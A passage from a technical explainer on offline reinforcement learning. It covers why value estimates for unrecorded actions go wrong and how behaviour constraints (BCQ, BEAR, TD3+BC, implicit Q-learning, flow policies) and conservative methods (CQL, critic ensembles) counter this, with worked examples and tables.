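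A bad policy can even produce better training data than an expert one. On two simple tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching for a target with a two-joint arm, DDPG learned from just 5,000 steps of random actions. These tasks are small enough for random actions to reach most of the states that matter. In larger tasks, such as making a robot walk, a random policy rarely gets far enough to produce useful data.

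### Which maximum does the damage?

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the concurrent experiment on 57 Atari games. Their agents used Double DQN, which gives some protection against maximization bias. The passive agent, which received the same training samples in the same order as the active one, still generally failed to learn well. In about 12 games it greatly overestimated some action values, and the overestimates grew during training. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average.

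Ostrovski and colleagues tested whether bootstrapping was the cause by giving the passive agent the active agent's training targets. The passive agent no longer overestimated values relative to the active agent, but it still performed badly in all but the easiest games. They concluded that bootstrapping amplifies the problem but is not its root cause.

Another experiment started with a well-trained agent and an exact copy of it. The original stopped learning and kept playing to generate data, and the copy trained on those data. The copy's performance collapsed in all but the easiest games, although it began with a good policy and learned only from that policy's behaviour. It also collapsed when it learned by regression on the returns that followed each action, with no bootstrapping and no maximum in the targets. Its predictions were accurate for the actions that the original usually took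 but poor for the rest. The copy still chose the action with the highest prediction, and this maximum alone was enough to ruin the policy.

These results limit how much any correction to the training target can help offline. Even a perfect target improves only the estimates for recorded actions, and the greedy policy compares those estimates with guesses about the values of all other actions.

Ostrovski and colleagues also restored some of the missing correction by letting the passive agent act and mixing its own experience into its training data. The gap between the agents shrank substantially when this experience made up 10% to 20% of the data, and disappeared when it made up half. Extra training on the other agent's data made the passive agent worse.

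### The dispute over the DQN replay data

Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019), in *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that ordinary off-policy methods could learn well from a fixed dataset. They trained five DQN agents on each of 60 Atari games and saved all their experience, about 50 million steps per agent. New agents then learned from these records alone, with no constraint keeping their policies close to the data.

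The table shows their median scores after five times as many training updates as the original DQN. A score of 0% matches random play, and 100% matches the fully trained online DQN. Adam is a newer optimizer than the one in the original DQN. QR-DQN estimates the whole distribution of returns instead of only its average, and random ensemble mixture (REM) trains randomly weighted averages of many value estimates.

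| Offline method | Median score | Games in which it beat online DQN |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 83.4% | 17 |
| DQN with Adam | 111.9% | 41 |
| QR-DQN | 118.9% | 45 |
| REM | 123.8% | 49 |

These are the best scores reached during training. Agarwal and colleagues tested each agent in the game regularly to find them, because performance declined if training went on too long. Without access to the game, they could not have used these tests to decide when to stop training, so the scores somewhat overstate how well offline learning performs. They still show that methods with no safeguard against unfamiliar actions can outperform the agent that produced the data.

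Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tested DQN, QR-DQN and REM on nine Atari games. They trained one DQN agent for 10 million steps, stopped its learning, and used this single policy to collect another 10 million steps of data. The policy took random actions 20% of the time in 80% of episodes, and almost never in the rest. All three methods performed poorly. Even the best, QR-DQN, generally scored below the noisy policy that had collected the data, and value estimates diverged as they had in Hopper. BCQ scored highest in every game, but in most it only matched the partly trained DQN without its random actions.

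The replay dataset was five times as large as the benchmark's, but size alone does not explain the conflicting results. Agarwal and colleagues also trained QR-DQN and REM on a random 10% of the replay data, about 5 million steps, which is half as much as in the benchmark. On most of the five games they tried, both methods still performed about as well as the online DQN, but performance collapsed with only 1% of the data.

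The more important difference is how many different policies produced the data. During training, a DQN agent's estimate of which action is best keeps changing. The agent overrates an action, tries it in many states, learns from the results and switches to another. The replay dataset contains all of these attempts, so it often includes the results needed to correct a new agent that overrates the same action. The benchmark's policy preferred one action in each state and took others only at random. In a game with 18 actions, each of the others would appear in only about 0.9% of the steps.

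Ostrovski and colleagues' experiments with copied agents support this explanation. A copy's performance declined more slowly when it trained on a fixed buffer of a million steps, collected while the original was still learning, than when it received unlimited new data from a single fixed policy. The variety in the buffer slowed the decline but did not prevent it. Enlarging the buffer in the two-agent experiment had a similar effect.

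The choice of algorithm matters too. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the final-buffer experiment on three simulated robots. TD3, which uses the smaller of two critics' values, clearly outperformed both offline DDPG and the agent that had collected the data, and did about as well as BCQ. They argue that when the data are diverse, extrapolation error may cause only weaker methods such as DDPG to fail. They did not repeat the concurrent or imitation experiments, where the data are less varied.

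Varied data may be hard to get in practice. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues collected their data with a single policy because real systems generally run one policy for a fixed period, and there is little reason to record the results of actions expected to be bad. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes overestimation of unfamiliar actions as difficult to solve offline, and proposes building the training targets from actions whose values are less uncertain.

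## How do behaviour constraints keep the maximum inside the data?

In a state with one recorded action and nine whose values the agent could only guess, choosing the action with the highest estimate earned less than repeating the recorded one. A behaviour constraint limits or penalizes the choice of actions unlike those in the dataset, without correcting the guesses themselves. The methods differ mainly in which actions they take the maximum over, and in whether their training targets use a maximum at all.

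### Only recorded actions

The strictest answer is to allow only actions that the dataset records in the state in question. Fujimoto and colleagues applied this rule to tabular Q-learning by changing the target to

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'\,:\,(s',a')\in\mathcal{B}} Q(s',a')$$

where $\mathcal{B}$ is the dataset. In their two-state example, the agent can no longer get stuck in state 2 by choosing B, because the only recorded action there is A.

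In a deterministic environment, the method's estimates are guaranteed to converge to the values of the best policy that uses only recorded state-action pairs, provided that the dataset is "coherent" and the usual conditions on learning rates and sampling hold. A dataset is coherent if every next state in it also appears as a state with a recorded action, unless the episode ends there. Data collected as whole episodes always satisfy this. Extrapolation error in a deterministic environment comes only from state-action pairs missing from the data, and a policy restricted to recorded pairs never reaches a missing one. Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that the learned policy matches or beats the behaviour policy from any state in the data. Strictly, this requires the data to include every action that the behaviour policy might take.

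The guarantee does not hold when outcomes are random. In the earlier example with two patients, the constraint permits the drug because the dataset contains it, but the drug's estimated value is still twice its true value. A maximum over recorded actions also tends to favour actions whose few recorded outcomes were lucky, so the constraint doesn't remove maximization bias among the recorded actions.

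### Batch-constrained Q-learning with networks

With continuous actions, a dataset hardly ever contains the same state twice, so "recorded in this state" has to become "similar to what the data would contain in this state". BCQ, the deep version of the method, computes each training target as follows:

1. A generative model, trained on the dataset, proposes $n$ actions for the next state $s'$. The model is a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that turns random numbers into actions resembling the recorded ones.
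2. A second network adjusts each proposal by at most $\Phi$. Training pushes the adjustments towards higher critic values.
3. Two critics value each adjusted action. BCQ takes a weighted average of the lower and higher values, with more weight on the lower.
4. The highest of the $n$ results enters the target.

The finished policy chooses actions in much the same way. With $n = 1$ and $\Phi = 0$, BCQ is behaviour cloning. As $n$ grows and $\Phi$ reaches the full range of actions, it approaches Q-learning. The number of proposals matters because a larger sample is more likely to include rare actions. If the model proposes a badly overestimated action 0.1% of the time, ten proposals include it about 1% of the time, but a thousand include it 63% of the time.

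Atari games have few enough actions for a network to estimate the probability of each one in the data. The version that Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues built for their benchmark takes the maximum only over actions whose estimated probability, divided by that of the most likely action, exceeds a threshold. If three actions have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the ratios are 1, 0.5 and about 0.17, so a threshold of 0.3 keeps the first two. A threshold of 0 gives ordinary Q-learning, and a threshold of 1 gives imitation.

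Fujimoto and colleagues compared BCQ's value estimates with the returns its policy collected in the three Hopper experiments. The estimates were highly stable in all three, unlike those of DDPG and of DQN with discretized actions.

### Matching the data or staying inside them

A policy can stay close to a dataset in two senses. A density constraint requires it to take each action about as often as the behaviour policy did. A support constraint restricts it to actions that the behaviour policy took reasonably often, but lets it take those actions at any frequency.

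The difference matters most when the data come from policies of mixed quality. Suppose that in one state a poor policy supplied 90% of the records and always took action A, worth 2. A good policy supplied the other 10% and always took B, worth 10. The critic's estimates for A and B are correct, but its estimate for a third action, C, is 15, although C is worth 0 and never appears in the data. A network fitted to the recorded actions gives C a probability of 0.1%, since such models seldom give an action zero probability.

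Copying the data earns 2.8 on average. A support constraint that excludes actions with a probability below 5% lets the agent choose B every time and earn 10. A density constraint usually limits the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the learned policy $\pi$ and the behaviour policy $\pi_b$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_b) = \sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_b(a)}$$

A limit of 0.1 allows the agent to choose B, the good action, only about 26% of the time. Choosing B every time requires a limit of $\ln 10$, or about 2.3, but that limit would also allow the agent to choose C, the bad action, about 43% of the time.

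Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, made the case for constraining support. If the behaviour policy acts almost at random, they point out, a policy that matches its probabilities must also act almost at random, even when the data are sufficient to learn a much better one. They analysed Q-learning with a maximum restricted to a set of policies $\Pi$, and bounded the average loss compared with the optimal policy. Up to a constant factor in the first term, the bound is

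$$\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,C_\Pi\,\delta \;+\; \frac{\Delta_\Pi}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $\delta$ is the largest error that one round of updates makes for any allowed policy, averaged over the states in the data. $C_\Pi$ measures how much more often the allowed policies can visit a state than the data do. It is 1 if $\Pi$ contains only the behaviour policy and may be infinite if $\Pi$ contains policies that reach states outside the data. $\Delta_\Pi$ is the largest loss in value that the restriction can cause in one update. Enlarging $\Pi$ lowers $\Delta_\Pi$ and raises $C_\Pi$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the two factors are 9,900 and 100, so the bound is far too loose to predict an actual loss, but it describes the trade-off.

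The argument for a support constraint also assumes that the critic is about equally accurate for every action in the support, however rare. Kumar and colleagues consider this reasonable for large networks, but training gives rare actions little weight, which is a known cause of extrapolation error. They tried giving rare actions more weight, as their theory recommends, and it didn't help much.

The BEAR algorithm trains an actor to maximize the critics' values while keeping its maximum mean discrepancy from the data below 0.05. This statistic compares two sets of sampled actions using the average similarity within each set and between them. An exact calculation would compare the densities of the two distributions. BEAR uses only four or five samples, which is too few to estimate how often each action occurs but can be enough to detect actions far from the data. In simulations with data from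 a one-dimensional normal distribution and ten or fewer samples, a uniform distribution over the same range had a slightly lower discrepancy than the normal distribution itself.

Kumar and colleagues also compared the critics' estimates with the policies' actual returns, using data from a partly trained agent. On the simulated robot Walker2d, BCQ's estimates tended to fall increasingly far below the returns, while BEAR's were more stable. On Ant, the two methods had similar errors. When the researchers replaced BEAR's constraint with a KL limit, the estimates often diverged on Hopper and Walker2d, although the KL version worked well on HalfCheetah. BEAR itself was still somewhat unstable, and its performance sometimes declined in long runs.

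### How large an error defeats a KL penalty?

Many methods subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the objective instead of imposing a limit. In each state, the policy then maximizes

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_b)$$

where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. The best policy has a simple form. Define

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_b(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_a \pi_b(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\beta}$$

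Taking logarithms gives $Q(a) = \beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi_b(a)} + \beta\ln Z$. Substituting this into the objective cancels $\pi_b$ and leaves

$$\beta\ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two policies are the same, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy. Its probabilities are the behaviour probabilities multiplied by $e^{Q/\beta}$ and rescaled to add up to 1.

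The relative probability of two actions is therefore

$$\frac{\pi^*(a_1)}{\pi^*(a_2)} = \frac{\pi_b(a_1)}{\pi_b(a_2)}\; e^{\,[Q(a_1)-Q(a_2)]/\beta}$$

If $a_1$ is 1,000 times rarer than $a_2$ in the data, the policy makes the two equally likely when the estimated value of $a_1$ is higher by $\beta\ln 1000 \approx 6.9\beta$. If it is higher by $10\beta$, $a_1$ becomes 22 times as likely as $a_2$. The required advantage grows with the logarithm of the rarity, so for an action a million times rarer than $a_2$, an error only twice as large is enough to make the two equally likely. A large enough error can therefore make any action likely unless its behaviour probability is exactly zero.

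Applied to the state with actions A, B and C, the formula gives these policies:

| Penalty weight β | A (worth 2) | B (worth 10) | C (worth 0, estimated at 15) | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0.5% | 99.5% | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 40% | 60% | 4.0 |
| 2 | 13% | 78% | 9% | 8.0 |
| 5 | 64% | 35% | 1% | 4.8 |
| Very large | 90% | 10% | 0.1% | 2.8 |

A weak penalty lets the false value of C dominate, and a strong one makes the agent copy the poor policy. A weight of about 2 works well here, but choosing it requires knowing the error in the estimate for C. The best weight also depends on the units of the reward, because multiplying every value by ten has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by ten.

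### TD3+BC

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to build a constraint into TD3 by changing little more than one line of code. In their version, TD3+BC, the actor maximizes the critic's value minus the squared distance between its action and the recorded one:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{B}}\Big[\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s)) - \big(\pi(s)-a\big)^2\Big], \qquad \lambda = \frac{2.5}{\text{average of } |Q(s,a)|}$$

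The only other change is to rescale each state feature to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the dataset.

Dividing by the average value makes the balance independent of the units of reward and stops general inflation of the estimates from overwhelming the cloning term. Suppose that near a recorded action the critic's value rises by $g$ for each unit the action moves. Moving a distance $x$ adds $\lambda g x$ to the actor's objective, and the cloning term subtracts $x^2$, so the actor moves by $\lambda g/2$. If the average value is 100 and $g = 20$, the actor moves 0.25 on a range from −1 to 1. If all the values become ten times as large, $\lambda$ falls to a tenth and the actor still moves 0.25. But a false peak with a slope of 200, among values that still average 100, would move the actor to the limit of the range.

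The squared distance has a drawback when good actions in the same state differ. If half the recorded actions are to steer fully left (−1) and half fully right (+1), the action with the smallest average squared distance to them is 0, straight ahead, which may not appear in the data.

Fujimoto and Gu judged TD3+BC mainly by the returns its policies earned, which are only indirect evidence about the critic. Without the cloning term, performance was poor except on some datasets of random actions. Replacing the constant 2.5 with 2 or 3 made practically no difference, but 1 and 4 hurt performance on some tasks. They also found that the returns of trained policies varied greatly from one episode to the next, both for TD3+BC and for the other offline methods they tested.

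### Improving the policy only once

The methods so far keep a constrained maximum, or an actor that approximates one, in the training targets. Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, removed the maximum from the targets. Their critic estimates the behaviour policy's values with Sarsa's target, which uses the action recorded in the next step. Once the critic is trained, they improve the policy only once. This improvement still needs a constraint, since it may compare value estimates for recorded actions with guesses about unrecorded ones. One version draws several actions from a cloned policy and takes the one with the highest value, and another maximizes the value minus a KL penalty.

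Stopping after one step avoids what Brandfonbrener and colleagues call iterative error exploitation. Suppose that the fixed dataset causes the same error $\varepsilon(s,a)$ in every round of updates, whatever policy the critic is evaluating. The estimated values of a policy $\pi$ are then

$$\hat{Q}^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,\varepsilon(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Errors in the estimated action values act as an additional reward. Each policy improvement step moves the policy towards actions whose values are overestimated, and these tend to lie where data are scarce and errors are larger. The next evaluation uses the same data, so it repeats these errors and the policy moves further in the same direction.

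They tested this explanation by tracking the values of 1,000 state-action pairs on HalfCheetah while an algorithm repeatedly improved its policy. The critic used in training overestimated the returns from those pairs. They then trained new critics for the same policies from scratch on a separate dataset. These critics did not have the same upward bias, although their squared error tended to grow as the policies moved away from the data. Scarce data therefore make values harder to estimate, and repeated optimization against the same estimates adds the upward bias.

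In a small grid world with one reliably good state and many bad states with noisy rewards, one round of policy improvement produced a better policy than further rounds did. But repeated improvement did far better when the behaviour policy visited the noisy states more often and the good state less reliably. It also had a clear advantage on datasets of random actions from the robot tasks.

A single improvement step is not enough when success requires several improvements in a row. Suppose an earlier state offers two actions. The first gives no immediate reward and leads to the state with actions A and B, while the second ends the episode with a reward of 5. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the one-step critic assigns the first action a value of $0.9 \times 2.8 \approx 2.5$, because the behaviour policy usually takes A next. This value is correct for the behaviour policy, but it leads the agent to choose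 the reward of 5. An agent that plans to take B next should value the first action at 9.

### Implicit Q-learning

To find that value without a guess about an unrecorded action, an agent needs the maximum over recorded actions alone. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, approximate it with a regression on the recorded actions. Alongside the critic they train a second function, $V(s)$, with the loss

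$$L(u) = \big|\tau - \mathbf{1}(u<0)\big|\,u^2, \qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

where $\mathbf{1}(u<0)$ is 1 if $u$ is negative and 0 otherwise, and $a$ is always a recorded action. At $\tau = 0.5$ this is ordinary least squares, so $V$ learns the average value of the recorded actions. At $\tau = 0.9$, an action valued above $V$ counts nine times as much as one valued the same distance below it, which pulls $V$ upwards. The result is called an expectile.

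In the state where 90% of the records have a value of 2 and 10% have a value of 10, the loss is smallest when the weighted distances on both sides balance:

$$\tau \times 0.1\,(10 - V) = (1-\tau)\times 0.9\,(V - 2)$$

| τ | Learned value $V$ | Value of the earlier action, $0.9V$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| 0.95 | 7.4 | 6.7 |
| 0.99 | 9.3 | 8.4 |

The learned value approaches 10, the value of the best recorded action, and never exceeds it. The false value of 15 for C has no effect because no record contains C. With $\tau$ at 0.9 or more, the agent also makes the right choice one step earlier, where the alternative is worth 5. Kostrikov and colleagues prove more generally that if the estimates are exact, then as $\tau$ approaches 1, $V(s)$ approaches the highest value the agent can reach with actions the behaviour policy might take. A higher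 $\tau$ also makes the regression harder. They used 0.7 for robot locomotion and 0.9 for maze tasks with the Ant robot.

The critic is trained with ordinary least squares on the target $r + \gamma V(s')$. Keeping the two functions separate prevents lucky outcomes from inflating an action's value. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 half the time and a state worth 0 otherwise. Ignoring the discount, an expectile of these outcomes at $\tau = 0.9$ would be 9, but least squares gives the correct average of 5 if the data reflect those odds. But as $\tau$ approaches 1, errors in the values of recorded actions matter more, so ordinary maximization bias returns.

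After the values are learned, a separate step trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions, with weights proportional to $e^{(Q-V)/\beta}$. With enough data and a flexible enough policy, this gives the same formula as the KL penalty, but the training targets for the values never depend on the policy.

Kostrikov and colleagues tested how accurate the values were in a U-shaped maze with a reward of 10 at the goal. A quarter of all moves led to a random state, and the dataset combined one optimal path with 99 paths of random actions. The one-step method's values fell towards zero too quickly with distance from the goal, and its policy was far from optimal. With $\tau = 0.95$, implicit Q-learning's values closely matched the optimal ones. The maze is small enough for exact comparison, so the result is weak evidence about the size of the errors in larger tasks.

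### Flow policies

Later work has sought policies that can represent separate groups of recorded actions, such as steering left or right, without averaging them. Flow matching does this by learning to transform random noise $z$ into an action through many small steps. But training such a policy against a critic requires calculating how the value depends on every step. According to *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this is often unstable and takes a lot of computation.

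Park, Li and Levine (2025), in *Flow Q-Learning*, avoid the problem by training two policies. The flow policy $\mu_\theta$ learns only to imitate the data. A second policy $\mu_\omega$ turns the same noise into an action in a single step, and training makes it maximize

$$Q\big(s,\mu_\omega(s,z)\big) - \eta\,\big\|\mu_\omega(s,z)-\mu_\theta(s,z)\big\|^2$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the constraint. If half the recorded actions are −1 and half are +1, the flow policy turns about half of the noise values into each. The penalty pulls the one-step policy towards −1 for some noise values and +1 for others, and not towards 0 for all of them.

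A large enough critic error can still outweigh the penalty. For a noise value that the flow policy maps to −1, switching to +1 adds a penalty of $4\eta$, so the switch raises the objective whenever the critic values +1 above −1 by more than $4\eta$. The same is true if +1 is an unrecorded action that the critic overestimates. In practice the actor changes gradually, so it may not reach +1 if the actions in between have low values.

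Several newer methods still use one flow policy to imitate the data and a separate, fast policy to seek high-value actions. *GoldenStart* (2026) uses the critic to guide the starting noise and adds control over the policy's randomness. *Flow Matching with Injected Noise for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adapts the approach for agents that continue learning online after offline training. *Unleashing Flow Policies with Distributional Critics* (2025) uses a critic that estimates the whole distribution of returns. Other work, such as *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026), keeps an existing algorithm's value learning and changes only how the actor improves.

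*From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) combines a one-step flow policy with implicit Q-learning. The method's values depend only on the recorded actions, and the flow policy affects only which actions the agent finally takes. In Flow Q-Learning, by contrast, the critic's targets depend on the one-step policy's actions, so an error large enough to outweigh the penalty can still spread to earlier states.

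## How do conservative methods lower the value of unsupported actions?

Conservative methods lower the critic's estimates for actions that the data do not support, and then let the agent freely choose the action with the highest estimate. A behaviour constraint, by contrast, leaves the critic's errors in place. Ideally, each estimate would fall by exactly its error, but the errors are unknown. Conservative Q-learning instead bases the reduction on how rare an action is in the data. Other methods base it on how much several critics' estimates of an action's value differ, or how much several environment models' predictions of the state that follows it differ.

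### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar, Zhou, Tucker and Levine proposed conservative Q-learning (CQL) in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. It adds two terms to the critic's usual loss:

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{B},\,a\sim\mu}\big[Q(s,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{B}}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{B}}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]$$

The first term takes states from the dataset $\mathcal{B}$ but draws actions from a chosen distribution $\mu$. High values for these actions increase the loss, so training pushes them down. The second term has a minus sign, so training pushes up the values of recorded actions. The last term is the ordinary squared difference between an estimate and its training target $y$. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction and is not a learning rate.

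If a table stores the values, we can find the result of one round of training exactly. For a single state, the part of the loss that depends on $Q(a)$ is

$$\alpha\,\mu(a)\,Q(a)-\alpha\,\pi_b(a)\,Q(a)+\tfrac12\,\pi_b(a)\big(Q(a)-y(a)\big)^2$$

where $\pi_b(a)$ is the behaviour policy's probability of taking the action and $y(a)$ is its average target. The loss is smallest where the derivative is zero:

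$$\alpha\big(\mu(a)-\pi_b(a)\big)+\pi_b(a)\big(Q(a)-y(a)\big)=0$$

Solving for the new estimate gives

$$Q(a)=y(a)-\alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a)}{\pi_b(a)}-1\right)$$

An action's value falls if the action is more likely under $\mu$ than in the data, and rises if it is less likely. The table shows the changes for $\alpha=1$ in a state with two actions.

| Action | Probability in the data | Probability under $\mu$ | Change from the downward term alone | Change from both terms |
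|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.11 | +0.89 |
| Rare | 0.1 | 0.9 | −9 | −8 |

When action values are stored in a table, the upward term adds $\alpha$ to every action's value. This makes the estimates less pessimistic without changing how actions rank within a state.

### A bound on the policy but not on each action

If the common action's target was correct, its new estimate is 0.89 too high, so CQL can overestimate individual action values. It does bound the average value of the actions the policy takes, provided that $\mu$ is that policy. In the example, this average changes by $0.1\times0.89-0.9\times8\approx-7.1$.

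The average can never rise. For any policy $\pi$, the penalty averaged over the policy's own actions is

$$\sum_a\pi(a)\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_b(a)}-1\right)=\sum_a\frac{\big(\pi(a)-\pi_b(a)\big)^2}{\pi_b(a)}\;\ge\;0$$

Expanding the square on the right gives the left-hand side, because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. The penalty is zero only if the policy matches the behaviour policy. Bootstrapping then adds up the penalties from later states. If every state were like the one in the table and $\gamma=0.9$, the policy's estimated value would be 71 below its true value, a valid but very loose lower bound.

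The upward term has to use the behaviour policy. Suppose it used a uniform distribution instead, and the policy chose the common action 70% of the time. The penalty for the policy would be

$$0.7\times\frac{0.7-0.5}{0.9}+0.3\times\frac{0.3-0.5}{0.1}\approx-0.44$$

A negative penalty raises the policy's value. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues prove that any distribution other than the behaviour policy makes the penalty negative for some policy.

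The bound also assumes that the targets reflect the true averages. In the earlier example of a drug that cured both recorded patients but actually works half the time, a policy that always gives the drug matches the data, so CQL's penalty is zero and the drug's estimated value remains twice its true value. To cover such sampling errors, the theorem requires a larger $\alpha$ when there are few records, and the required $\alpha$ grows without limit as the policy approaches the behaviour policy.

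The formula divides by each action's probability in the data, so it is undefined for actions that never appear there. The squared error does not constrain the values of these actions, so in a table the downward term would lower them forever. The proofs avoid this by assuming that every action has a nonzero probability in the data. In a network, the estimates share parameters, so lowering one without limit would eventually worsen the fit for recorded actions.

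### Which actions to push down

CQL could evaluate each policy fully, with $\mu$ equal to that policy, before improving it, but this would be slow. The usual version instead sets $\mu$ from the critic's current values, making each action's probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$. This distribution maximizes the average value plus a bonus for randomness, so it concentrates on whichever actions look best at the moment. The two added terms become

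$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{B}}\Big[\ln\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_b}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big]$$

The downward pressure on an action weakens as its value falls. To see the effect, take the earlier state with actions A, B and C, but suppose that C now makes up 0.1% of the records and has a false target of 15. A makes up 89.9% and B the remaining 10%. Solving for all three values together, with the targets held fixed, gives:

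| Strength $\alpha$ | A (worth 2) | B (worth 10) | C (worth 0) | Greedy action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 15 | C |
| 0.01 | 2.0 | 9.96 | 9.98 | C |
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 9.2 | 6.8 | B |
| 1 | 2.7 | 3.7 | −0.1 | B |
| 10 | 3.0 | 1.5 | −2.7 | A |

Any correction strength $\alpha$ between about 0.01 and 1.8 makes the agent choose B, the best action. At $\alpha=1$ the estimate for A is too high and the estimate for B is far too low, but B's is still higher. A much stronger correction penalizes B so heavily for being rare that the agent chooses the common action again.

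In a table, this is a behaviour constraint. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues prove that the policy with the highest value under CQL maximizes the return estimated from the dataset minus a penalty for differing from the behaviour policy. The penalty is the sum of squares above, and it increases much faster than the KL divergence as actions become rarer. For a policy that always takes an action with probability $p$ in the data, the KL divergence is $\log(1/p)$, while CQL's penalty, before multiplying by $\alpha$, is $1/p-1$. This is 999 when $p$ is one in a thousand and nearly a million when $p$ is one in a million, so an error would have to be about a thousand times larger to overcome the penalty for the rarer action.

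However, a rare action can still have enough data for an accurate estimate. An action that makes up 1% of a million records has 10,000 recorded outcomes, but with the same $\alpha$, CQL penalizes it as heavily as an action that appears once in a dataset of 100 records.

### Predicted and actual returns

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues tested the bound on Hopper, the one-legged robot, by comparing the critic's average value for the learned policy with the discounted return the policy earned. The table shows the critic's value minus the return, so a negative number is an underestimate.

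| Method | Partly trained policy's data | Mixed data | Partly trained and expert data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | −7.5 | −11 | −43 |
| CQL without the upward term | −157 | −23 | −151 |
| Lowest of 2 critics | 26 trillion | 15 million | 3.7 million |
| Lowest of 20 critics | 885,000 | 2,470 | 24,050 |
| BEAR | 4.3 | 1,399 | 66 |

Both versions of CQL underestimated the actual return on average on all three datasets, but the underestimates were much smaller with the term that raises the values of actions in the dataset. These results cover only one robot, and an average estimate below the actual return doesn't rule out overestimates in particular states.

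They also compared the highest value among randomly chosen actions with the value of the recorded action. Under CQL, the recorded action generally had the higher value. Under BEAR, which constrains behaviour by comparing samples of actions, the highest-valued random action generally came out ahead, and on expert data the gap grew during training. BEAR's policy on those data eventually got worse. This fits the idea that a behaviour constraint can keep the agent away from overestimated actions for a while without correcting their values.

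### Disagreement between critics

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes pessimism as subtracting a penalty from each value estimate in proportion to its uncertainty. Ensemble methods try to measure that uncertainty directly by training several critics on the same data from different random initial parameters. The critics' values should be close for familiar actions and spread out for unfamiliar ones, so their spread can serve as the uncertainty.

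*Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021) lowers the value of unsupported actions by giving soft actor-critic $N$ critics instead of two. The training target uses the lowest of the critics' values, and the actor learns to maximize the lowest value too. In online learning, a small ensemble mainly offsets the overestimation that comes from maximizing over estimated values, but in offline learning the ensemble must also keep the actor away from actions that the actor can never test.

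Taking the minimum is similar to subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation. If the critics' values for an action are normally distributed with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then on average

$$\min_{i\le N}Q_i\;\approx\;m-c_N\,\sigma$$

where $c_N$ is 0.56 for two critics, 1.54 for ten and about 3.0 for 500. More critics make the penalty larger wherever they disagree, but hardly matter where they agree. An and colleagues checked this on HalfCheetah with ten critics. Throughout training, random actions received a much larger penalty than actions from the behaviour policy, and the difference widened with more critics.

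The method needed 500 critics to learn stably on one Hopper dataset. An and colleagues traced this to critics whose values slope in the same direction around recorded actions. Suppose two critics both value a recorded action at 10, and their values rise by 20 and 22 per unit of change in the action. At a distance of 0.25 they give 15 and 15.5, so the minimum is 15 and there is almost no penalty, even though the dataset contains no evidence for the rise. If the slopes were 20 and −20, the values would be 15 and 5, and the minimum would be 5. A robot's action has several dimensions, and if the slopes agree along just one of them, the actor can change its action along that dimension with almost no penalty.

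The improved method, EDAC, adds a term to the loss that penalizes similar slopes across the critics at recorded actions. On the Hopper tasks, it needed fewer than 50 critics, while the version without this term needed 200 to 500. It also ran faster than CQL, which takes time to sample the actions whose values it lowers.

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, who proposed CQL, argued that earlier uncertainty-based methods had performed poorly offline because they require very accurate estimates of uncertainty. An and colleagues, who use ensembles of critics, objected that penalizing every unfamiliar action wastes the network's ability to generalize, since it can sometimes accurately predict the value of an action that isn't in the data. On data from partly trained policies, their methods chose a wider range of actions than CQL did. The safety of choosing from a wider range depends on the critics' estimates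 differing from one another wherever they are wrong.

### How shared targets can defeat the penalty

In An and colleagues' method, all the critics train on the same pessimistic target. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) showed that this common design can produce optimistic estimates. The alternative is to train each critic on its own value for the next state and subtract the penalty only when training the policy.

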